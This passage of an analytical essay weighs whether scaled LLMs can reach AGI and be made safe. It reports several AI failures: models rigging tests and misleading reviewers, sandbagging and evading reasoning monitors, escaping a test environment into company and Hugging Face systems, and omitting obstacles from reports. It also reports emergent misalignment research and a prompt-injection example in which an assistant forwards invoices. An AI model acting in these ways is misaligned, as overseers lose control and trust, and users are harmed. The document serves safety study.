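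Many employers need a success rate much higher than 80%. Kwa and colleagues could not confidently measure a 95% horizon, and METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all very short.

### Proofs that models must sometimes be wrong

LeCun's argument depends on $e$ staying above zero, and several theorists claim to have proved that it must. Their work is about hallucination, which usually means a false statement that a model presents as fact.

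In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli used a method that Georg Cantor invented for comparing infinite sets. They list every possible model and every possible question, then construct an answer key that contradicts the first model on the first question, the second model on the second, and so on:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
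| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Answer key | no | yes | no |

Every model on the list gets at least one answer wrong. The proof rules out a model that would be right whatever the correct answers were. It doesn't show that the key contains any question a person would ask, or how often a model will be wrong. It also counts "I don't know" as an error whenever the key has a different answer. The proof doesn't cover a model that can look up the key, because it applies only to answers the listed models work out by themselves.

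Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, build on this proof and claim that each model hallucinates on infinitely many questions. Their printed argument contains a slip. On question $k$ it contradicts model $k \bmod (k+1)$, which is always model $k$, so it contradicts each model only once. Contradicting the models in the order 0, then 0, 1, then 0, 1, 2 and so on repairs the proof.

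They also rely on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If an LLM were wrong about only finitely many programs, adding a table of the right answers for those would produce the program that Turing proved impossible. But this assumes that the LLM must always answer yes or no. A model could instead run the program for a million steps, answer "yes" if it stops and "I don't know" otherwise, and never be wrong.

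Mohsin and colleagues say that these results hold for any architecture. The results therefore apply equally to a JEPA and to AXIOM, and also to people if a computer could in principle simulate a brain, so they can't be a reason to prefer one design over another. The paper's further claims, such as that LLMs make poor use of long contexts, concern particular designs, but Mohsin and colleagues suggest remedies for these, such as different training and other forms of attention. Their slogan that "LLM failures scale with capability" doesn't follow from the theorems, which don't address whether failures become more or less common.

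### Why models guess

Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech gave a more practical explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that it hasn't seen. If many birthdays appear only once in the training text, many others probably don't appear at all. Statisticians use the share of items seen once to estimate the chance that the next item will be new. By a similar argument, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

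The argument applies to models that always give an answer with roughly the right confidence, as pretraining encourages. Kalai's group stresses that a finished system need not hallucinate, since a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and say "I don't know" to everything else. More data would help with facts that become common, but some facts will always be rare, so a model has to learn when to abstain or look something up.

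Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers compete on discourage models from saying "I don't know". Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing raises a model's expected score even if it has only a 5% chance of being right. They propose deducting points for wrong answers. With a three-point deduction, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% confident.

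OpenAI's figures for two small models on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, show how misleading accuracy alone can be:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The newer model knew slightly less but made about a third as many errors. Progress in reducing errors has been uneven. In November 2025 the company Artificial Analysis put 6,000 deliberately difficult questions to leading models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got the most right, 53%, but it gave a wrong answer, rather than declining to answer, to 88% of the questions it didn't get right. The models were answering from memory, so a user of a model with web search should expect much lower error rates. The results also show that $e$ depends partly on what developers reward.

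### Agents at work

OpenAI has published figures on the tasks that its own researchers give to agents. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated share that agents completed on their own between March and October 2026 rose as follows:

| Human time needed | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures allow another rough test of LeCun's formula. Doubling a task's length should square the chance of success, so 46% should fall to 21%, and March's 23% to 5%. The real declines were much smaller. The longer tasks may have involved easier kinds of work, but the figures don't suggest that length is the main obstacle. The kind of work made a large difference. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

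Still, a success rate of 46% on tasks of 2 to 4 hours is far below what METR's horizons suggest, since Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours in February. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that software can mark, and that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing. METR partly agrees. Its tasks need little background knowledge, and it found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. OpenAI's figures are also estimates for whatever work its researchers chose to delegate, so they aren't a clean measure of ability.

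*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), a harder test from the research firm SemiAnalysis, covers professional tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. The best agent scored 12%. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* identifies that agent as Claude Opus 5.5 and reports that every model scored zero in law. Safety filters lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in some fields. Kan and colleagues designed the test to be difficult for the best models, so 12% is not an estimate of how often agents succeed at ordinary office work.

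Users also need to know when an agent has failed. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. Suppose an agent succeeds at 46% of three-hour tasks, and an employee redoes the rest from scratch. If checking the agent's work takes half an hour, the employee spends an average of 2.1 hours per task and saves almost an hour. If checking takes two hours, the average rises to 3.6 hours, which is longer than doing the task without the agent.

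## Whether systems built this way can be made safe

An agent that succeeds at something its user never wanted can do much more harm than one that fails at its task and wastes the time of whoever has to check it. VERSES's phrase "adaptable, safe or sustainable" combines two charges that are easy to confuse, that LLMs are too weak to become AGI and that an AGI built from them would be unsafe. The second charge doesn't support the first. If anything, the two conflict, because a system that can't cope with unfamiliar situations is unlikely to escape its developer's control, though it may give somebody bad medical advice.

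Bengio's warning assumes that such systems will become very capable. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that even a system that only imitates people could surpass them, since its developer can run many copies at once and the copies can exchange information very quickly. LeCun says that nobody can reliably control an LLM, but he has also played down the danger of catastrophe, partly because he thinks LLMs are so limited.

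The criticisms about adaptability and safety overlap in one respect, because a model's skills and its restraint both have to carry over to situations its training didn't cover. If both carry over badly, the model is merely clumsy. It is dangerous if its skills carry over well but its restraint doesn't.

### Why critics expect trouble

Whatever aims an LLM has are spread across billions of weights adjusted during training, not written in its code as the definition of winning is in a chess program. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, argues that developers therefore don't know what objectives their models have, and that a system trained to imitate people may pick up their goals as well as their language.

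Developers can test a model's behavior in only a sample of cases. A panel of 24 researchers that included Russell wrote in AAAI (2025) that nobody can test such general systems exhaustively. A model that passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as 0.03%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, it would fail 300 times a day if people used it a million times a day. This estimate holds only if the tests resemble real use.

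Another weakness is that an LLM receives its developer's rules, the user's request and any web page it reads as one sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part begins, but only training makes the model treat the parts differently. A well-written database program, by contrast, keeps commands and data separate, so it never runs a command that a customer types into the surname box. An LLM assistant that summarises email may follow an instruction in one of the messages to forward the user's invoices to a stranger. Willison named this attack prompt injection in 2022. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to it than GPT-5.6 Sol. But training a model to ignore such messages does not guarantee that it always will, and an attacker needs only one message that works. A harness that requires the user's approval before sending anything gives firmer protection,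 but it interrupts the user more often.

Bengio and colleagues add that reinforcement learning can give an agent the wrong goal in three ways:

- **Misspecification.** The reward leaves out something that people care about. An agent that earns reward when a program passes its tests may alter the tests.
- **Misgeneralization.** The agent learns a goal that fits the training cases but differs from the intended one. If reviewers catch every flaw during training, "write good code" and "get the reviewer's approval" lead to the same behaviour. They come apart once the agent writes code that its reviewers can't follow.
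- **Reward tampering.** The agent takes control of whatever issues the reward.

An agent can also reach nearly any goal more easily if it stays switched on and has plenty of money and computing power. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect capable agents to seek these things whatever their final goal. They can't say how likely a catastrophe is, but they argue for precaution because the harm could be irreversible. That is a reasonable basis for caution. However, the self-preservation argument applies to agents that pursue a goal consistently over long periods, and it is unclear how closely current LLM agents fit that description.

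### A narrow lesson with broad effects

The best-known controlled experiment on unwanted generalization comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with Python code and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code in more than 80% of new coding tasks, as one would expect.

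The researchers then asked it questions that had nothing to do with code, such as how to make a quick buck. Some of its answers praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or expressed a wish for power over humans. A second model scored each answer, and the researchers counted an answer as misaligned if it was coherent but clearly harmful in intent. On eight questions, 20% of the answers were misaligned. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that Betley's group picked those eight because the answers were interesting, and that the rate on 48 questions chosen in advance was 6%. The original GPT-4o almost never gave misaligned answers.

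Two comparison models were trained on different code, one on secure code and the other on insecure code that the user had asked for, for example to teach a class on security. Neither became broadly misaligned in the group's tests. The second model had seen the same kind of security hole, so the bad code alone can't explain the effect. The effect seems to depend on the assistant deceiving its user in the training examples.

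In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law and car maintenance, and by using reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. Further training on about 200 harmless examples suppressed the effect completely, which suggested an easy remedy.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) then found, in *Conditional misalignment*, that such remedies can hide the problem. They mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and asked the same eight questions with and without an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the insecure training examples.

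| Model | Insecure code in training | Misaligned, plain question | Misaligned, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

A developer who asked only the plain questions would have concluded that all four models were almost free of misalignment. Models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful examples also remained misaligned when a prompt contained cues related to code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) raises a different doubt about quick repairs, tracing most of the apparent speed of one repair to a difference in the length of the training answers. When researchers equalised the lengths, they could repeatedly make the same model misaligned and then aligned again.

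Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models showed it consistently. Both had more than 200 billion parameters, and across all the models the effect tended to be stronger in larger ones. However, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which covers eight open models and 13 sets of training data, reports no clear relationship with size, so it is too early to say that scaling makes the problem worse. Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the effect usually appeared late in training. In five of the seven cases where it appeared, they could have avoided it by stopping earlier and still kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task.

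Stopping early works only if the developer knows what to test for, and Dubiński's Python prompts show how easily a test can miss the trigger. But no developer fills a training set with deliberately harmful code. Wang and colleagues report the result closest to ordinary practice, in which models learned to exploit flaws in the grading of real coding tasks. These models became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, though not broadly malicious.

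### What models absorb from human text

Wang and colleagues studied GPT-4o to find out why training on bad code can lead a model to praise Nazis. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, some of which people can interpret. One feature, which they called a "toxic persona", became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed the bad behaviour.

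Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents from an open pretraining corpus for text that activates such features. They found recurring stories about villains and domination. On this account, pretraining teaches a model to write in the voices of many kinds of characters, and later training selects one of them. If the later training includes examples of an assistant secretly harming its user, it is more likely to select a villain.

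This gives defenders of LLMs their best reply to Russell. An older worry about AI was that a machine told to rid a house of mice might burn the house down, because nobody had told it that people value houses. An LLM is trained on enough human writing to interpret the request as intended, so its developer only has to bring out a character that already acts on human values, rather than write those values out as a formula. Harmless examples quickly repaired Wang's models, which suggests that good conduct may generalize broadly too.

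The reply works well against the fear that a machine won't understand what people want, but less well against the fear that it won't act on that understanding. A model needs the same knowledge of human values to write a convincing villain as to write a trustworthy assistant, and Dubiński's results suggest that a small cue in the prompt can determine which one the user gets.

### Training away known faults

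Training clearly reduces misbehaviour that developers can measure. In August 2026 Anthropic announced an unusually broad test of this. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave the research itself to agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents worked on ten faults, including deception, prompt injection, power seeking and sycophancy, which means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. For each fault the experiment went like this:

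1. Four agents surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours.
2. Each of the five proposed a training method. A monitoring model read the code and rejected forbidden shortcuts, such as using a stronger model's answers.
3. The agent trained a small open model, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, for about half an hour on one chip.
4. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks and disqualified any method that significantly reduced general ability.

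The score is the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closes:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{score after} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}$$

If a model tells the truth under pressure 40% of the time and training raises this to 91%, the method has closed 85% of the gap to 100%. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of this share across the benchmarks. They couldn't neglect a difficult benchmark, because the mean is zero if any benchmark fails to improve.

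Across the ten faults, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. They also improved scores on a benchmark that the agents never saw, and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Claude Sonnet 5 then spent about 60 hours devising training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had received only part of its safety training. This data, about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released.

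The comparison with people overstates Claude's advantage. On deception, Claude's methods closed 85% of the gap, while proposals from six experienced researchers averaged 20%. But Claude had more than 150 attempts, while the researchers had one each and could not revise it. Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

The main limitation, as the title's phrase "well-characterized" suggests, is that an agent can reduce a fault only if somebody has already named it and built a test for it. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is where Bengio and colleagues expect unwanted goals to arise. The agents doing the research were themselves a small example of the problem, since a monitor found cheating in 39 of their 1,601 runs. In most of these cases, the agents resubmitted an unchanged method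 in the hope of getting a better score by chance, but in eight they tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan.

### How much of the reasoning people can read

The monitor could catch those agents because they tended to write down what they were doing. One called resubmission "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In Wang's experiments, some models that had learned to give bad advice mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their chain of thought. Developers had nothing like this with earlier kinds of neural network, and it is an advantage of systems that reason in text.

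In 2025 Pachocki and several OpenAI colleagues signed a paper that called monitoring a model's written reasoning valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo. One reason is that training can teach a model to hide its reasoning. Suppose honest work on a coding task earns an average reward of 0.60, and rigging the tests earns 0.95. A monitor that reads the reasoning catches 40% of the rigging, and each caught attempt receives −1 instead of 0.95. Rigging now earns only 0.17 on average, less than honest work. But a model that rigs the tests without mentioning it in its reasoning still earns 0.95, so many researchers advise developers not to penalise what a model writes there.

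OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to underperform without being caught, it could do so. The news site Transformer quotes the company as saying that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Astra also sometimes got past the monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI found no sign of messages concealed in innocent-looking text.

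These tests show what Astra can do on request, not what it does unprompted. OpenAI reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company. This figure is hard to interpret if models can tell when they are being tested. A model that misbehaves in 2% of the tasks it thinks are real, and never in those it recognises as tests, will show a rate of 1% if it recognises half the tests. Tests based on real tasks from OpenAI's staff should be harder to recognise than invented ones, so at least part of the improvement is probably genuine.

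The next model continued the trend. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's findings that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as its predecessor on most alignment tests. OpenAI also found that it showed more signs of knowing it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors of its reasoning. thezvi argues that similar scores mean safety is falling behind, because stronger models create harder problems and make the tests less trustworthy.

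Changes in network design could hide more of a model's reasoning. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses looped transformers, which run their internal activity through the same layers several times before producing a token. This lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique much further. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on governance at OpenAI, urged Pachocki to lead an effort towards an industry standard for readable reasoning.

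Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects the usual ways of auditing models to become less reliable as pretraining improves. In his post for OpenAI, he proposes limits on training that would stay in place until developers have, for example, a successor to monitors that read the chain of thought. Being able to read a model's chain of thought therefore supports the case for the safety of LLMs in 2026, but Pachocki doesn't count on it for later models.

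### Agents outside their limits

In July 2026 OpenAI models got past the limits of a test environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's infrastructure and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Стандарт's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара* reports that an internal research model, which OpenAI never meant to release, played the main role. OpenAI then suspended some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks while it strengthened isolation and monitoring.

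Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. If so, the incident is weak evidence of risk to ordinary ChatGPT users. But every model exists inside the company before release, often with fewer restrictions, so safeguards added only at release cannot prevent this kind of accident.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) mentions a series of later incidents in which test versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models accessed other organizations' platforms online. In late September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what kind of work it had done. OpenAI also briefly stopped training its most capable systems, and resumed after cutting off their internet access. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra,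 although it had found the model more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles from its reports.

An agent may exceed its authority simply because training rewarded it for finishing tasks more consistently than it punished overstepping, so these incidents don't prove that the models have hidden ambitions. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra also shows that its tests can detect such a fault before release. Still, the incidents show that current training doesn't reliably keep agents within their limits. They also count against the charge that LLMs are too weak, since a system that couldn't adapt to unfamiliar surroundings is unlikely to have found its way out of a test environment.

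### LeCun's guardrails

LeCun says his design would be safer because it could act only in ways that satisfy objectives its engineers had written. Its planner would solve a problem of this form:

$$\min_{a}\; C(\hat{s}(a)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_i(\hat{s}(a)) \le 0 \;\text{ for every } i$$

Here $a$ is a sequence of actions, $\hat{s}(a)$ is the outcome that the world model predicts, $C$ is the cost, which measures how far that outcome is from the goal, and each $g_i$ is a guardrail. One guardrail might forbid a household robot from swinging its arm while holding a knife near people. An LLM's refusal to do something dangerous is a learned behavior that a clever prompt may overcome, whereas LeCun's guardrails would apply to every plan, whatever the user said.

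That is an advantage for limits that engineers can express in measurable terms, such as speed or force. But it depends on the world model's predictions, and searching for the best plan tends to find their mistakes. V-JEPA 2 examined 8,000 possible movements before each action. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is dangerous, but the world model's predictions make it look safe and excellent. A planner that considers one plan has a 0.1% chance of encountering such a plan, while one that considers 8,000 independent plans is almost certain to encounter at least one and will choose it if nothing else looks better.

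The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes made a more basic objection in 2023. In his 2022 paper, LeCun gives the agent a fixed module of built-in drives, similar to pain or hunger in animals, and a second module that learns to predict how well those drives will be satisfied. LeCun hopes that suitable drives will make the agent behave well towards people, but he doesn't specify what they are. Byrnes replied that nobody knows how to write such drives, and that this is the unsolved problem of AI safety.

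V-JEPA 2 illustrates the difficulty on a small scale, because it scores outcomes only by their closeness to a photograph of the goal. If the arm puts the cup in the right place but knocks over a glass outside the picture, the outcome still counts as a perfect match. A guardrail against harming people would have to detect harm in the world model's vectors. A network trained on examples could do this, but then part of the objective would again be a trained network that engineers couldn't fully verify.

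LeCun argues that engineers will improve objectives and guardrails step by step, the way they made jet engines reliable. He also compares guardrails to the laws that societies use to steer people and companies. Bengio and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same comparison, because people with enough at stake work hard to find loopholes in laws. Step-by-step improvement works when failures are small enough to survive and visible enough to correct. It would probably work for a household robot, but it is much less certain to work for a system that can conceal its failures.

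### A predictor without goals

Bengio proposes building a system with no goals, called Scientist AI, so that nobody has to specify the right one. One part would generate theories that could explain the observed data, and the other would answer questions by estimating probabilities under those theories. An LLM learns to continue what people write, including their lies, whereas a Scientist AI would try to explain why somebody wrote a sentence. It could conclude that the writer was lying without learning to lie itself.

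Bengio and colleagues want to use it to help scientists, to assist research on safer AI, and as a guardrail for agents. The guardrail would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and block the action if that probability exceeded a limit. Averaging over theories can change the decision. Suppose the best-fitting theory has a probability of 90% and puts the chance of harm at 0.1%, while a rival theory with a probability of 10% puts it at 30%. If the limit is 1%, relying on the best-fitting theory alone would allow the action, but the weighted average is 3.1%, so the guardrail would block it.

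They also want the system to predict what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist. Otherwise, its announcement that a bank will fail might cause a run that makes the bank fail. They expect the system to become safer with more computing power, because its training objective has a single best solution, which a larger system should approach more closely.

The 2025 proposal is a research plan without equations or a working system, and several parts of it look difficult. Nobody can average over all possible theories, so Bengio and colleagues would use neural networks to approximate the average, and somebody would then have to verify those networks. The guardrail also needs a definition of harm, which is still a specification problem, although judging whether a particular action is harmful is easier than writing a complete objective in advance.

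It is also not hard to turn a good predictor into an agent. A user could ask which action is most likely to bankrupt a company, have software carry out the answer, and repeat. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some people will build agents deliberately, which is one reason they want guardrails. Their design could reduce the risk that a system develops unwanted goals, but it can't control what people use the system for. The design is also not an argument against scaling, because the system would be a large neural network that benefits from more compute.

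### Readable beliefs

Active inference makes an agent's aims easiest to inspect, at least in small systems, because the agent's preferences and beliefs are explicit. In a heating system, for example, anyone can look up the target temperature and the system's estimate of the room's temperature.

This readability depends on variables with clear meanings, such as position and colour. An agent that handles contracts would need a variable for whether a client has really consented. If it learned that variable from data, engineers would have to work out what it had learned, much as they do with features inside an LLM. Byrnes's objection to LeCun also applies here, because a preference that everyone can read may still be the wrong one.

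The drive to gain information adds a hazard that an ordinary reward doesn't. In AXIOM's games, it led the agent to places where it lost points. A more capable agent with the same drive might open a valve or test a lock because it was unsure what would happen. The designer can reduce the weight on information or forbid particular actions, but must foresee which experiments are dangerous. AXIOM has only moved coloured shapes around a screen, so the fact that it has done no harm is no evidence of how a version with access to a company's servers would behave.

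## Whether data, compute and returns can keep scaling going

How soon these hazards matter depends on how much further developers can scale current methods. Two 2026 reports from the same Stanford institute seemed to disagree about that. The AI100 study, for which a panel of experts assesses the field every five years, published *AI Goes Mainstream* in November. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, the panel credited scaling with the main advances of the past five years but found that developers are running short of new, high-quality data and that compute for frontier models costs too much. The panel thinks further progress will come mainly from better algorithms, smaller models and letting models reason for longer. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report*, an annual collection of data on the field, had concluded that AI capability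 "is not plateauing. It is accelerating".

One of the Index's examples is weak. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a year. But OpenAI said in February 2026 that the test no longer measured coding ability well, partly because some of its problems had appeared in models' training data.

The two verdicts also conflict less than they appear to. The Index describes what systems can do, while the panel judges whether the inputs can keep growing, and better algorithms can raise capability for years even as data run short. The panel's verdict is mainly about pretraining, because the panel treats longer reasoning as a successor to scaling. Developers who spend more compute on each answer consider that scaling too. The best public evidence on pretraining came out about ten days later.

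### Thirteen models on the same code

Pachocki's loss figures cover 13 OpenAI models, all tested on the same code from the company's codebase. Kaplan (2026) responded in December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Jared Kaplan, whose group measured scaling laws for language models in 2020, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table combines these figures with Pachocki's.

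| Model | Released | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| Model behind the new mathematics | – | about 0.76 | – |

Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the losses, one falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and the other by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70, the loss at which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities, would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

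However, the first line's rate of 0.022 averages a steep drop and a plateau. Loss fell by 0.08 within about a year between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then hardly moved for almost three years, apart from GPT-4.5. So OpenAI had already seen one rapid fall that didn't last.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a plausible account of the plateau. OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then, around March 2026, it finished a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Having solved its pretraining problems, the company could apply the accumulated research and use computing capacity that it had built up in the meantime. On this account, the steep line shows a backlog clearing, and its slope says little about the coming years. The average from GPT-4 to the model at 0.76 is about 0.04 a year, roughly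 a quarter of the new rate. gw offers this as the explanation that others have to beat, without claiming to know that it is right.

### Is the curve real?

thezvi reports that Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. A small test set is less of a problem than it sounds for comparing models, because every model faces the same text and an unusually hard file raises all their losses. The greater risk is that one company's code is unrepresentative. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, mentions the share of code in the training mix as one of the things developers tune. A developer that raised this share would probably lower its loss on code without making the model better at law or history.

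Another problem is that with GPT-4o, OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. Suppose the new one cuts the same code into 5% fewer tokens. Each token then carries more information and is harder to predict. GPT-4's penalty of 0.91 on each of 1,000 tokens, 910 in all, would become 0.96 on each of 950 tokens, even though the model predicts the code equally well. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be a clear improvement on GPT-4, and the plateau would partly disappear. It isn't clear whether OpenAI corrected for this. But the switch happened in 2024, so it can't explain the fall in 2026.

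Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, has suggested reporting the loss per byte of text instead of per token, which would remove the problem. As a limited outside check, Microsoft tested its own MAI-2 on the same code with the same tokenizer, with OpenAI's permission. It got a loss of 0.819, which Suleyman puts in the same range as GPT-5.6 Sol's. So at least one other developer has reached losses far below GPT-4's.

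OpenAI's data are therefore strong evidence against the idea that further pretraining had stopped improving models by 2025, but much weaker evidence for any particular rate of future progress.

### The same loss, very different abilities

Kaplan's comparison shows that loss misses much of what a model can do. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on the index. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, while their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. OpenAI acknowledges more generally in its post that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss.

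To interpret these gaps one has to know how the index works. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to the results of many models on many benchmarks:

$$\text{score of model } m \text{ on benchmark } b = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $a_b$ is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If $a_b$ is 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty scores 73%, and one 20 points above it scores 88%. Because Epoch estimates all these numbers together, it can compare GPT-4 with a model that took none of the same tests. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives the number of benchmarks as 37.

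Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index grew by about 15 points a year after April 2024, almost twice as fast as before. At that rate, the gap between GPT-4o and o1 is about a year of progress. This comparison uses the index's own scale, which depends on the S-shaped curve, and ten points near the top may not be worth as much to a user as ten points near the bottom.

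The acceleration began while OpenAI's pretraining loss was flat. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* links it to three changes that happened at about the same time: more inference compute, more reinforcement learning, and models that write out their reasoning. Of the four measures Epoch examined, the one based on WeirdML did not accelerate. WeirdML is a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. If so, the faster progress is partly confined to the kinds of work developers train for.

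The mismatch between the index and the loss data reversed in 2026, when OpenAI's loss broke its trend but the index did not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. This would explain both periods. Better use of long reasoning could have raised the index while loss stood still, and if that improvement slowed as pretraining recovered, the index could have stayed on trend. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that had less review than its usual reports.

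Anthropic's progress may have sped up again. METR investigated the company from the inside and concluded that its capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports that METR's researchers estimate the use of AI in research could account for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, progress without that help would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw no strong diminishing returns, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, the part most relevant to whether scaling can continue.

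A less dramatic explanation, from the blogger nostalgebraist in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, is that Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reasoning RL a year after OpenAI did. Splitting Epoch's index by company shows that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, but the frontier has not doubled its speed twice. A single improvement reaching two companies at different times would give no reason to expect another doubling.

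### More compute or better ideas?

OpenAI has not said how much of the fall in loss in 2026 came from new methods and how much from extra compute. If most of it came from new methods, proponents of scaling can say that developers are still training networks to predict tokens and that the networks are still improving. Critics can say that pretraining made no progress for almost three years at one of the world's richest AI companies until its researchers developed new methods.

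The data support critics who said that more compute without better methods would disappoint, but they don't support LeCun's view that predicting tokens is the wrong objective, because the curve records improvements in predicting tokens. Looped transformers, which Astra reportedly uses, are a new network design, but they are much closer to the standard transformer than a JEPA is.

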